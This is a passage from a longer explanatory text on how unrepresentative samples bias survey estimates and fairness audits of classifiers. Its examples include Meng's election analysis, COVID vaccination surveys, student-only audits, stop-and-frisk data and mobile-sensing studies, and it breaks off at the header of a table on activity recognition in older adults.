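The figure of 400 is a rough guide, because the 2.3 million people were spread across many polls with different methods, and Meng applied one survey's correlation to all of them. If the target population is the 137 million people who voted, instead of everyone eligible, the same difference in response rates gives an effective sample size of about 1,150, which is still only about 0.05% of 2.3 million.

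Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024, when the survey had 60,000 respondents, and again found that it included too few Trump voters. The results by state resemble the table for the city. Texas had 4,222 respondents and Vermont had 85, but before weighting their effective sample sizes for Trump's vote share were 19 and 12. No state had an effective sample size above 22. The survey covered a roughly similar share of voters in each state, so the larger samples in larger states were almost no more accurate.

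### Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination

Vaccination is another rare case with a nearly complete count, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected records of doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's figures with three online surveys in which American adults reported whether they had received a first dose.

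The largest survey, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, and its estimate in May 2021 was 17 points too high. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 responses per round, and its estimate was 14 points too high. If the CDC's count was off by up to 5%, the first error could have been anywhere from 14 to 20 points and the second from 11 to 17. The smallest survey, by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, had about 1,000 responses per round. Its largest overestimate was 4.2 points, in mid-May, and its 95% interval contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

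Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. By May, the Household Pulse survey's effective sample size was less than 1% of its nominal size. Weighting caused some of these losses, but bias caused most of them.

The Facebook survey invited a random sample of the site's active users every day, but it still missed people who were not on Facebook and users who ignored the invitation. A random draw from the university's student register would have the same weakness. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets and internet access to people who had neither.

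A survey's error can be larger even when the correlation is lower. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, also examined the Facebook survey in India, where it had about 25,000 responses a week. The correlation was about half as large in India as in the United States, 0.0040 against 0.0079, but the typical error was 38.5 points, against 13 in the United States over a comparable stage of the vaccination campaign. The effective sample size in India was 2. The Indian estimate was worse because the sample was a tenth of the size and the population far larger, so the survey covered a much smaller share of the population.

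### Why the sample cannot reveal its own bias

The correlation cannot be calculated from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has R equal to 1 and a correlation needs variation in both quantities. The laboratory could not find the figure of 0.035 by studying only its 10,000 students, because the figure comes from comparing them with the whole city, where accuracy is 81.5%. Meng points out that anyone who could calculate the correlation from the sample alone could use the formula to calculate the error and subtract it, which is impossible without some knowledge of how people got into the data.

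That knowledge can sometimes come from an earlier study. Chooi used the average correlation from the 2016 election to correct the raw 2024 results, which reduced the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. This worked because Trump's voters were similarly hard to reach in both years, and Chooi warns that the correction may work less well in future elections.

Sometimes even the direction of the error changes. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, a study of 34 German surveys of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59, found that 24 gave rates significantly too high and five significantly too low. Seven of the eight earliest gave rates that were too low, so a correction based on them would have made most of the later estimates worse. A laboratory testing a new classifier usually has less information than either group of researchers, because nobody has ever measured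 the classifier's accuracy on all the adults in the city.

The formula also treats every recorded score as correct. In their reply, *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a perfect random sample claims to be vaccinated. Working backwards from the resulting error would give a large "correlation", even though the selection was faultless. The question wording differed across the three American surveys, so false answers may account for some of the 17 points. The drowsiness audit would have the same problem if its reaction-time test misjudged who was drowsy.

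### One dataset, many correlations

The correlation between being in the data and the quantity being averaged differs from one quantity to another. If half of the laboratory's 10,000 students are women, as in the city, the correlation for being a woman is zero and the sample gives the city's share of women exactly. For accuracy, the correlation is 0.035. For being a student, it is 0.30, and the sample puts the share of students among adults at 100% when it is 10%. In the 2016 election survey, the correlation centred on zero for Hillary Clinton's voters but was −0.005 for Trump's, even though the respondents were the same.

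The correlation can also change while the people in the data stay the same. Suppose the laboratory retrains its classifier on student data, and accuracy rises from 95% to 99% for students but stays at 80% for everyone else. An audit on the same 10,000 students will show a 4-point improvement. Accuracy across the whole city rises by only 0.4 points, so the audit's error grows from 13.5 points to 17.1.

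The main defence of large convenience samples is that they can track changes and make comparisons even when their overall level is wrong. Reinhart and Tibshirani designed the Facebook survey for those purposes and argue that an effective sample size of 10 or 20 is the wrong measure of it. They calculate that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on one of its worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Bradley and colleagues object that the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so its trend was wrong too.

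The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that both sides are partly right. The American survey had a typical effective sample size of 10,113 for the weekly change in vaccination, compared with 15 for the overall rate. The typical error was 0.7 percentage points for the weekly change and 13 for the overall rate. But the true rate was rising by only about 3.5 points a week, so the survey overstated the increase by about a fifth. Over three months, these weekly errors added up to most of the 13-point error.

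Yang and colleagues also tested a gap between groups, the kind of figure a fairness audit reports. The Facebook survey's effective sample size was 1,999 for the difference in vaccination rates between American women and men, compared with 7 for the overall rate. The estimated gap was still too small, at 5 percentage points when the true gap was typically about 7. The survey's rates were too high for both women and men, so subtracting one from the other removed much of the error. Subtraction would leave more of the error in a survey whose errors differed more between the sexes.

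## Why a gap measured on students can differ from the gap in the population

The gap between women and men among students can differ from the gap in the whole city, because recruiting students doesn't make the errors in the two figures equal. Subtracting one figure from the other removes only the error they share, as in the Facebook vaccination survey. An auditor may therefore accept that 95% is far too high for the whole city and still be misled by the comparison between women and men.

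### A hidden gap and a reversed gap

In the laboratory's audit, the classifier was right for 95% of women and 95% of men. Suppose that among the city's other adults it is right for 75% of women and 85% of men, which averages out at the 80% used so far. Students make up 10% of each sex, so accuracy in the whole city is

women: 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 75% = 77%

men: 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 85% = 86%

The classifier mislabels 115,000 of the city's 500,000 women and 70,000 of its 500,000 men. The student audit shows no gap, and it would show none even if the laboratory tested every student in the city.

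Now change only the students' figures, to 97% for women and 93% for men.

| | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gap: students | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Hidden gap: whole city | 77% | 86% | −9 points |
| Reversed gap: students | 97% | 93% | +4 points |
| Reversed gap: whole city | 77.2% | 85.8% | −8.6 points |

In the reversed case, the auditor would report that the classifier has a higher error rate for men. A developer who acted on that report might collect more men's faces for the next round of training, even though the error rate is highest for women outside the university.

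Errors of this size also occur with real data. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its selection rates for women and men in California differed by 1 percentage point. Measuring this gap on people from each of the other states gave results that were wrong by about 13 points on average. The researchers set the largest tolerable gap at 20 points, so an auditor using people from Nebraska, Wyoming, Utah, Idaho or either of the Dakotas would have wrongly failed the model. Selection rates depend partly on how many people earn more than $50,000, so some of the difference may reflect actual earnings rather than the model's mistakes.

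*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) used US Census records to test whether regular updates to an employment classifier had narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people. Updating narrowed the gap by 0.69 points on average when every record counted once, but widened it by 0.53 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represented. The records and predictions were the same both times. The changes are small and reported without a margin of error, but they show that the direction of a result can depend on the population it describes.

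### The condition for a gap to carry over

For either sex, the error in the student figure is

error = share who are not students × (students' accuracy − other adults' accuracy)

In the hidden-gap example, the error is 0.90 × 20 = 18 points for women and 0.90 × 10 = 9 points for men. The 9 points common to both cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other, so the gap measured on students is off by the remaining 9. It equals the population gap if and only if the two errors are equal. If students are the same share of each sex, this requires accuracy to fall by the same number of points for women and men outside the university.

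If the proportion of students differs between two groups, the gap measured on students can differ from the population gap even when accuracy falls equally for both groups from students to non-students. Suppose 12% of women and 8% of men are students, and accuracy is 15 points lower among non-students of both sexes. Student accuracy is then higher than population accuracy by 13.2 points for women (88% of 15) and 13.8 points for men (92% of 15), so the measured gap is off by 0.6 points.

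Assuming that accuracy falls by the same number of points for both sexes is also less natural than it may sound. The classifier is wrong for 5% of students and 20% of other adults, four times as many. Suppose its error rate quadruples for both sexes, from 6% to 24% for women and from 4% to 16% for men. The 2-point gap among students then becomes an 8-point gap among other adults and a 7.4-point gap in the city as a whole, even though women's error rate is 1.5 times men's in every case.

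High average accuracy limits how large a gap can be. With equal numbers of women and men and an average accuracy of 95%, the gap cannot exceed 10 points, with one sex at 100% and the other at 90%. At an average of 80%, it can reach 40 points. A team that tests a classifier on the people it classifies most accurately will tend to find small gaps for this reason alone.

For the true positive rate, the share in the formula is the proportion of *drowsy* women, or of *drowsy* men, who are not students. If students are drowsy more often than other adults, they make up more than 10% of drowsy adults. The laboratory doesn't know this share because it has tested only students for drowsiness.

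### Recruitment that depends only on sex

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that a gap can stay the same under one kind of uneven recruitment. They study data that an earlier decision has filtered, such as a bank's repayment records, which cover only approved applicants. If a person's chance of being in the data depends only on the protected attribute (here, sex), each group's true positive rate, and therefore the gap, is the same in the data as in the target population.

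Suppose the laboratory drew 900 women at random from all the women in the city and 100 men at random from all the men. Each group would be typical of its sex. Because the laboratory calculates the true positive rate separately for each sex, the imbalance would not bias either rate, though having few men would make theirs less precise. The laboratory's actual sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men looks ideal in a composition table, but its gap can still be wrong because they are all students.

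The theorem no longer applies once the chance of inclusion also depends on other features that affect the classifier's performance. Recruiting with posters on a campus makes that chance depend on age, education and free time during the day. The sample's rates might still match the city's by luck.

Kallus and Zhou also show which way a group's true positive rate will move. It is higher in the population than in the data if the people whom the classifier correctly identifies each represent more of the population, on average, than the people it misses. Suppose the laboratory opens its study to the whole city and gets the same counts as before. It has 180 drowsy women whom the classifier caught, each representing 100 drowsy women in the city, and 20 whom it missed, each representing 300. The city's rate for women is then 18,000 / (18,000 + 6,000) = 75%, not 90%. If every drowsy man in the data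 represents 100 others like him, the men's rate stays at 80%, and a 10-point lead for women becomes a 5-point lead for men. (The same counting underlies the weighting formula that the two researchers propose as a correction.)

Their credit-card example shows that the selection rule can determine which group a classifier disadvantages, even when each rule keeps the same share of people. They took people whom a card company had accepted and divided them at the median age of about 32. They then removed the tenth with the lowest incomes and considered classifiers adjusted to have equal true positive rates for the two age groups among those who remained. Over a range of cut-offs, these classifiers would disadvantage the younger group among all the accepted applicants. When the researchers instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the classifiers would disadvantage the older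 group.

*How to be fair?* (2024) proves a related result about selection rates. If selection bias affects one group and not the other, a fair model can have a nonzero measured gap, even when the original population had no gap. An auditor who requires a gap of zero could therefore reject a fair model.

### Police stops in New York

Kallus and Zhou tested their argument on records of stop-and-frisk, a New York police programme in which officers stopped and questioned people in the street and sometimes searched them. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. The records cover only people the police chose to stop, and that choice varied with race and precinct.

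The researchers used records of police stops of people suspected of carrying a weapon. They trained a model to predict innocence, meaning that a search would find no weapon, and imagined the police using it to choose whom to search. They set a separate cut-off for each of five racial groups so that the model wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every group in the stop records. In a second version, they also equalised the share of weapon carriers whom the model missed, and the share of innocent people wrongly targeted was 14%. They then used census survey data on each precinct's population to estimate the same rates for the whole city.

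| Innocent people wrongly targeted | First version: stop records | First version: city | Second version: stop records | Second version: city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |

A model with no gap in the stop records had a gap of 9 points in the city, and white people had the lowest rate in both versions. The second version missed 20% of weapon carriers in every group in the stop records, but an estimated 22% of white carriers and 12% of white Hispanic carriers in the city.

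Nobody searched a random sample of New Yorkers, so the city figures are estimates that depend on assumptions. The main assumption is that, within each precinct and racial group, the model's other inputs have the same distribution among the public as among the people stopped. Those inputs include the officer's reasons for suspicion, such as "furtive movement", which are hard to define for someone no officer has ever stopped. The experiment is good evidence that a gap can change a lot when the mix of precincts changes, but weaker evidence of the exact rates New Yorkers would have experienced.

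### Easy cases and hard cases

A gap can also appear even when a classifier treats a woman and a man with the same features identically. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyse the best possible model, which uses everything its inputs reveal about the answer. Even this model will generally perform better for some groups than for others, because some groups contain a larger share of hard cases.

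In the invented city, suppose the hard cases are people whose glasses reflect light into the camera and hide their eyes. The best possible classifier is right for 97% of people without glare and 57% of people with it, whatever their sex. Glasses are more common among older people, and glare affects 5% of students, 55% of other women and 30% of other men. Accuracy is then 97% minus 40 points times the share with glare:

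- students of either sex: 97 − 40 × 0.05 = 95%
- other women: 97 − 40 × 0.55 = 75%
- other men: 97 − 40 × 0.30 = 85%

These are the figures from the hidden-gap example. The whole 9-point gap in the city comes from the mix of cases, and the student audit misses it because almost all students are easy cases.

A causal diagram of this problem has "age and glasses" in the middle, with arrows running from causes to effects. One arrow runs from "age and glasses" to "correct label", because glare causes mistakes, and another to "in the dataset", because young people are more likely to be students. A line connects "sex" to "age and glasses", because women and men in the city differ in age and in how often they wear glasses. No arrow runs directly from "sex" to "correct label".

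Every route in this diagram passes through the middle, so among people of the same age with the same glasses, neither sex nor being in the dataset makes a difference to accuracy. Results for each such group therefore apply to the city as well, provided the sample contains some of its members. The average for all women does not, because recruitment has changed the proportion of women in each group. Pfohl and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that a model can remain the best possible one in the full population while its average performance changes.

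If few women were in the training data, the classifier might be less accurate on women's faces at every age. The diagram would then need an arrow from "sex" to "correct label", and matching the mix of ages and glasses would not remove the gap.

Selection can also depend on the outcome being predicted, for instance if tired men skip the recording session more often than tired women. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, people with the outcome had a 50% chance of entering the data in one group and a 25% chance in the other, while people without it had an 80% chance in both. For people whose true risk of the outcome is 50%, the apparent risk in the selected data is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.80), or 38%, in the first group and 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.80), or 24%, in the second. A model trained on those data would learn these wrong figures, and testing it on data selected the same way would not reveal the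 error.

The share of a real gap that comes from the mix of cases varies by task. Pfohl and colleagues compared racial and ethnic groups in California census data. Differences in features such as age, education and occupation explained much of the variation in performance between groups for predictions of income, but generally not for predictions of who had public health insurance. They argue that unequal performance alone is weak evidence of a bad model. Even so, a woman in the city whom the classifier wrongly labels drowsy is harmed just as much whether glare or poor training caused the mistake.

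### What the student data prove without assumptions

An auditor can find what the data alone establish by assuming the most extreme results for everyone who wasn't tested. Students are 10% of the women in the city, and the classifier is right for 95% of these students. Its accuracy for all women in the city could therefore be anywhere from 9.5% (0.10 × 95%), if it is wrong for every other woman, to 99.5% (9.5% + 90%), if it is right for all of them. The same limits apply to men.

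The gap could therefore be anything from 90 points in favour of men to 90 points in favour of women. In the reversed example the range is about the same, from 89.6 points in favour of men to 90.4 in favour of women, so the data do not even establish which sex the classifier serves better. (These limits assume that the laboratory has tested every student. A smaller sample adds random error to them.)

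Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, apply this method to an experiment on six people, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Three treated people scored 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and three untreated people scored 0.1, 0 and 0.2. Nobody can observe how the treated people would have done without treatment, or how the others would have done with it. Filling in these missing outcomes with zeros and ones gives an average effect anywhere from −0.17 to 0.83, while the true effect in the example is 0.55. That range is 1 wide, out of a possible 2, because half of the outcomes are missing. In the city, where 90% are missing, it is 1.8 wide.

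Random selection would not shorten this range, because even if the laboratory had tested a random tenth of each sex, the classifier could in principle be wrong for everyone else. Kline and Masten similarly point out that randomising an experiment does not guarantee that two groups are alike, but makes large differences unlikely, with a probability that can be calculated from the design. An auditor cannot calculate such a probability for a sample recruited by poster, and so has to narrow the range with assumptions about the people who are missing.

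### Assumptions that narrow the range

The table starts from the hidden-gap example, in which students show no gap, and adds one assumption at a time about the city's other adults.

| Assumption about other adults | Accuracy for each sex in the city | Possible gap, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% to 99.5% | Up to 90 points |
| The classifier is right for at least half of each sex | 54.5% to 99.5% | Up to 45 points |
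| Accuracy is within 20 points of students of the same sex | 77% to 99.5% | Up to 22.5 points |
| Accuracy is within 3 points of students of the same sex | 92.3% to 97.7% | Up to 5.4 points |
| Accuracy differs from students' by the same amount for women and men | 9.5% to 99.5% | None |

The true gap is 9 points, so the answers in the last two rows are precise but wrong. The final assumption is especially tempting because it allows almost any accuracy and still fixes the gap at zero.

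An auditor who does not know how similar students are to other adults can calculate how large a difference between them a conclusion can tolerate. Kline and Masten call this limit the breakdown point. In the reversed example, students show a 4-point lead for women. If accuracy among other adults of each sex can differ from the students' by up to K points, the lead in the city could be as low as 4 − 1.8K, which reaches zero when K is about 2.2. The conclusion that women are better served could therefore be overturned by differences much smaller than the actual ones, which are 22 points for women and 8 for men.

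The student data provide only a weak test of these assumptions. The laboratory could check whether accuracy falls with age by the same amount for female and male students, but its data include only 20 women over 40, and mature students poorly represent other people their age.

Other assumptions concern how people got into the data. The strictest, a condition of Kallus and Zhou's theorem, is that only sex affects the chance of inclusion. The student sample clearly fails this condition, which an auditor can test by comparing the women in the sample with all the women in the census on age, education and employment, and then doing the same for men.

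A weaker assumption allows other recorded features to affect inclusion, but requires that inclusion be unrelated to the true answer among people with the same recorded features. The auditor cannot test this with the sample alone, because nobody has recorded the true answers of the people outside it. Kallus and Zhou give an example of how it could fail, in which loan applicants may go to another lender for reasons related to whether they would repay. The assumption helps only if every kind of person had some chance of being included. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, build this requirement into their method.

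If everyone had some chance of being included, an auditor can assume a limit on how much those chances varied. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes an earlier method that lets each person's unknown chance lie anywhere between two fixed values. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate for both sexes in an open online study, and nobody was more than three times as likely as anyone else to take part. For each sex, the sample has 19 correct labels for every wrong one, so the population has between 19 / 3 and 19 × 3. Accuracy for each sex is therefore between 86.4% and 98.3%, and the gap is at most about 12 points in either direction.

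*Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) says it is often reasonable to assume such limits. The assumption is not reasonable for the posters, because 900,000 adults had no chance of taking part. In an open study, the auditor could compare participation rates by age, sex and education with the census. If people in one category were ten times as likely to take part as people in another, a limit of three would be plainly wrong. Similar rates would be encouraging, but participants could still differ from everyone else in something nobody recorded, such as how tired they were.

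Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, instead limit how far the target population's features may lie from the sample's. They then find the largest gap possible in any population within that distance, holding fixed the shares of each group and of each true answer. Unlabelled videos of ordinary adults would help an auditor judge whether the chosen distance was large enough. If it covered only small differences among students, the auditor would learn little about the rest of the city.

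An auditor must also calculate the range separately for each fairness measure. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) used census income data to examine selection bias combined with proxy bias, which arises when researchers use a stand-in for the quantity they care about. The combined effect differed between fairness measures, so a reassuring range for the accuracy gap does not guarantee a reassuring range for the gap in true positive rates.

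The most direct check is to test some of the people the student sample leaves out. Suppose the laboratory draws 200 women and 200 men at random from the city's non-students, all of them take part, and the classifier is right for 75% of the women and 85% of the men. The standard error of that 10-point gap is about 4 points. Combining these results with the students' gives an estimated gap for the whole city of about 9 points in favor of men, with a 95% interval from 2 to 16. That interval is 14 points wide, compared with a range of 180 points before the non-students were tested.

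## Do results from students hold for other people?

The best-argued defence of student samples concerns experiments, which measure how much a treatment changes people's opinions or behaviour. It is much weaker for the error rates in a fairness audit. The few researchers who have tested classifiers across age groups have found large drops in accuracy, small drops and, in one case, better results for older people.

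### The case for student samples

Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, consider an experiment on persuasion. A researcher picks half of 200 people at random to hear a political message, then asks all 200 for their opinion of a policy. The treatment effect is the difference in average opinion between those who heard the message and those who did not. If the message moves everybody by 4 points, any sample, including one made up only of students, will show an effect of about 4 points.

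The harder case is a message that moves some people more than others. Druckman and Kam simulated it with three imaginary samples that differ in how settled people's opinions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the student sample, 90% of people score 0 and 10% score 1. Among political activists the shares are the other way round, and members of the public cluster around 0.5. The message works best on people with unsettled opinions:

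effect = 5 − 5Z

where Z is how settled a person's opinion is. The average effect is then 4.5 points among students, 2.5 among the public and 0.5 among activists. A researcher who took the students' figure for the public's would overstate the effect by 2 points.

Yet the student data are enough to avoid this mistake. If the researcher measures Z and lets the effect vary with it, the analysis will, on average, give the right values for both numbers in the formula from any of the three samples. This works even though only 20 of the 200 students have settled opinions. The researcher can then insert the public's average of 0.5 and get the right answer, 2.5. *Students as Experimental Participants* (2012), the published version of the argument, concludes that a convenience sample is a problem only if the effect depends on a characteristic on which the sample has "virtually no variance".

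Druckman and Kam also think that critics worry too much about who takes part and too little about the setting. In most experiments on political messages, participants have to watch whatever the researcher shows them. When two other researchers let participants choose whether to watch, the effects were much smaller. A random sample of the whole country would also have given the wrong answer if its members had been made to watch. Druckman and Kam therefore put the burden of proof on critics, who should name the trait that makes students different and explain how it would change the effect.

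Druckman and Kam's "Students as Experimental Participants" gives some evidence that students are less unusual than people assume. It compares college students with other adults in a 2006 American survey and finds no clear difference in average party allegiance, ideology, social trust or views on immigrants' contribution to society. The students did differ in political knowledge, attendance at religious services and where they got their news. Kam had earlier asked her own student participants the questions from a national election survey. They got 34% of the items on political figures right, compared with 27% for the national sample.

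Students and other people can respond differently to the same experiment. In a 2006 study, Mintz and colleagues gave students and military officers the same counterterrorism problem. The two groups differed in the decisions they made, the information they used and how they reached their decisions. Druckman and Kam reply that the cause is unclear because officers also differ from students in expertise, age and sex, all of which researchers could have measured. They criticize other comparisons, including one by Peterson from 2001, on the same grounds, saying that researchers sometimes report differences but rarely investigate what causes them.

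### Why an error rate is harder to carry over

With random assignment, many of the ways students differ from other people don't bias the estimate of a treatment effect, because the treated and untreated groups share them and they cancel when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. Suppose coffee shortens everyone's reaction time by 30 milliseconds. Students average 250 milliseconds without coffee and 220 with it, and other adults average 300 and 270. An experiment on students would measure the effect of coffee correctly, but its averages would be 50 milliseconds too low for other adults.

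An audit estimates an error rate, which is a level, like the 250 milliseconds, rather than a difference between a treatment group and a control group. Druckman and Kam accept that student samples are unsuitable for estimating the average level of a trait in the population, but point out that experiments are not designed to do this. Even if students and national samples showed the same treatment effect in every experiment, a classifier could still be wrong for 5% of students and 20% of everyone else.

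Sex is not randomly assigned, so the gap between women and men also lacks the protection that random assignment gives an experiment. Comparing two classifiers on the same people is closer to an experiment, but an improvement measured on students carries over to other people only if it is about the same size for everyone.

Druckman and Kam's remedy also works less well for an audit. In their simulation, the 10% of students with settled opinions respond to the message exactly as anyone else with settled opinions would. But the laboratory's few mature students may not resemble other people of their age, and a sample with nobody over 75 has no variation to model at that end of the range, so age falls under the exception that Druckman and Kam allow. Their reassuring comparisons also concern political attitudes, while a classifier that works from faces, movement or sleep depends on traits that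 change far more with age.

### Ranking people by depression risk

In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) found that signs of depression in phone data can differ with age. They studied 650 adults from across the United States. For 16 weeks between 2019 and 2021, an app on each participant's Android phone recorded the phone's location every five minutes and logged each time the person unlocked it. The researchers also estimated sleep from the unlocking times. Every third week, participants completed the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire on depression symptoms, with each item scored from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more counted as clinically significant depression.

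The classifier predicted from two weeks of phone data whether a person's score reached 10. Each participant supplied six cases, for a total of 3,900. The researchers split the participants into five groups, trained the classifier on four of them (520 people) and tested it on the fifth (130 people), rotating until they had tested everyone. They repeated this with 100 different random splits. Splitting by person matters because a classifier trained on someone's data can do well on that person's other cases just by recognising their habits.

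The classifier gave each case a risk score between 0 and 1. Adler and colleagues judged the scores by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The classifier's AUC was 0.55, while assuming that each person's first questionnaire result would never change gave an AUC above 0.80.

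A single AUC can hide errors between groups. Take four people with these risk scores:

| | Healthy | Depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Older | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The ranking is perfect within both the younger and the older group, so each has an AUC of 1. Together, the four people form four pairs of a depressed person and a healthy one. Three pairs are in the right order, but the depressed older person scores below the healthy younger one, so the overall AUC is 0.75.

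Adler and colleagues used two further measures to find such errors. One compares a group's depressed members with healthy people from all other groups (the background-negative-subgroup-positive, or BNSP, AUC). It is low if the classifier ranks the depressed members too low. The other compares a group's healthy members with depressed people from all other groups (the background-positive-subgroup-negative, or BPSN, AUC). It is low if the classifier ranks the healthy members too high. For the older people in the table, the BNSP AUC is 0 and the BPSN AUC is 1.

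This table follows an invented example in the paper, in which younger people use their phones more, the classifier treats heavy use as a sign of depression, and so it overlooks depressed older people. In the measured results, the classifier instead tended to rate older people as high-risk and younger people as low-risk, whether or not they were depressed. It ranked depressed people aged 65 to 74 above healthy people of other ages 67% of the time, but did so for depressed people aged 18 to 25 only 50% of the time. It correctly ranked healthy people aged 65 to 74 below depressed people of other ages only 46% of the time.

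Morning phone use probably explains part of this. The classifier treated frequent use between 6 a.m. and noon as a sign of low risk. More morning use did go with less depression among people aged 18 to 25 (an effect of −0.77 in standardised units), but it went with more depression among people aged 65 to 74 (+0.60). Older people also used their phones less in the morning, which raised their risk scores. Training data from people of student age alone would have contained only the younger group's pattern.

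The classifier also ranked depressed men below healthier women more often than it should have. Some of the other reversals involved income and employment. Regular daily movement was associated with less depression among employed people, but with more among people who were on disability benefits or had family incomes under $20,000. Few full-time students belong to either of the last two groups in the way a 50-year-old does, so a campus sample would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

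All participants used the same app and answered the same questionnaire, so differences in method probably didn't cause the differences between ages. But the sample was far from representative. It was 74% female and 82% White, only 22 people were aged 65 to 74, and three were older than that. The researchers recruited extra people with symptoms and dropped 288 of the original 938 participants for missing questionnaires. Their interval for the 67% figure, from 62% to 73%, comes from reshuffling the same participants, so it doesn't account for chance in which 22 older people joined. The age differences were small once the researchers adjusted for sex, income and other traits. Among healthy people, the average risk score was only 0.02 higher at 65 to 74 than at 18 to 25.

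Adler and colleagues contrast their AUC of 0.55 with the better results of earlier studies on small, uniform groups. This contrast is weak evidence of how much accuracy a classifier trained on students would lose on other people, because the earlier studies used other data and methods, and nobody trained a classifier on students and tested it on these 650 people. The reversal in morning phone use is better evidence because it shows a specific way a rule learned from young people would fail.

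### When more than the people changes

In 2022, Adler and colleagues used data from students in StudentLife and psychiatric patients in CrossCheck to predict how participants would rate their own sleep and stress. They left out one person at a time, trained a model on the others and tested it on that person. The training data came either from that person's own study or from both studies.

The researchers tried 432 combinations of model settings. The table shows how many significantly outperformed always predicting the average of the training data.

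| What the model predicted | Trained on the person's own study | Trained on both studies |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' sleep | 24 | 67 |
| Students' sleep | 19 | 35 |
| Patients' stress | 28 | 86 |
| Students' stress | 9 | 16 |

Pooling helped in every row, but even in the best row, four-fifths of the settings did no better than the guess. The extra data made a working model easier to find but did little to improve the best model, since the lowest errors were similar with and without pooling. The evidence about students is particularly limited because the researchers tested only people who had answered a question at least 30 times. That left 15 students for sleep and nine for stress.

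Every model tested on patients had been trained on data from other patients, never on student data alone. The results therefore support adding student data to data from the people of interest, but they don't show that student data can replace it. The researchers also tried training each model only on the records most like those of the person it would be tested on. This usually made predictions worse, perhaps because people with similar phone data can have quite different symptoms, or because the models had fewer records to learn from.

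Replacing the participants outright is a more direct test. Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025) did this for anxiety detection in *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* They recruited 111 students at their own institute in India and analysed data from 102 of them, with an average age of 21. Each student gave a short speech, joined a group discussion and sat an interview while sensors recorded their heart activity and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The students then rated their own anxiety. The researchers also used two public datasets, one with 95 young adults and the other, WESAD, with 15 people.

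| Tested on, after training on the students' speeches | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| The same students' speeches | 0.82 |
| The same students' group discussions | 0.62 |
| The same students' interviews | 0.60 |
| Other young adults' speeches | 0.62 |
| WESAD: a stress test and a quiet period | 0.74 |

Accuracy fell from 0.82 on the students' speeches to 0.62 on the other young adults' speeches, but this drop alone doesn't show that the new people were the cause. Accuracy fell just as far when the people stayed the same and only the activity changed. The 0.82 was also a generous starting point, because the researchers trained and tested on data from the same students.

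The result for WESAD is higher partly, I suspect, for a reason unrelated to its participants.

WESAD's "anxious" recordings come from people speaking and doing mental arithmetic in front of a panel, and its "non-anxious" recordings come from the same people reading magazines. These should be easier to tell apart than a nervous speaker and a calm one. The sensors also differed between the three datasets.

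The average best AUC across all pairings of the students with the outside datasets was 0.62 when both groups gave speeches and 0.67 otherwise. These modest figures still overstate the classifiers' performance, because Sahu and colleagues tried 155 combinations of method and measurements for each pairing and reported the one that scored best on the test data. In the speech-to-speech test with an AUC of 0.62, the classifier identified only 45% of the anxious cases. One of the two outside groups also consisted of young adults, so the study provides little evidence about whether a classifier trained on students would work for older people.

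### Classifiers trained on students and tested on older adults

Smartwatches use classifiers to tell whether the wearer is sitting, standing, walking or running. In *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults*, Khayami, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers on recordings from 46 of the students in WISDM, a public dataset of students performing set activities in a laboratory. They tested the classifiers on 14 younger adults, averaging 30 years old, and 13 people aged 61 to 90.

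The F1 score they use combines two percentages for each activity. For walking, these are the share of actual walking that the classifier finds and the share of its "walking" labels that are correct. A score of 100% means no mistakes. The table gives the scores for one of the six classifier designs they tried, with simple averages in the last row. For comparison, the table also includes versions trained on other members of the same age group.

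| Activity | Younger adults: trained on students | Younger adults: trained on their own group | Older adults: trained on students | Older adults: trained on their own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
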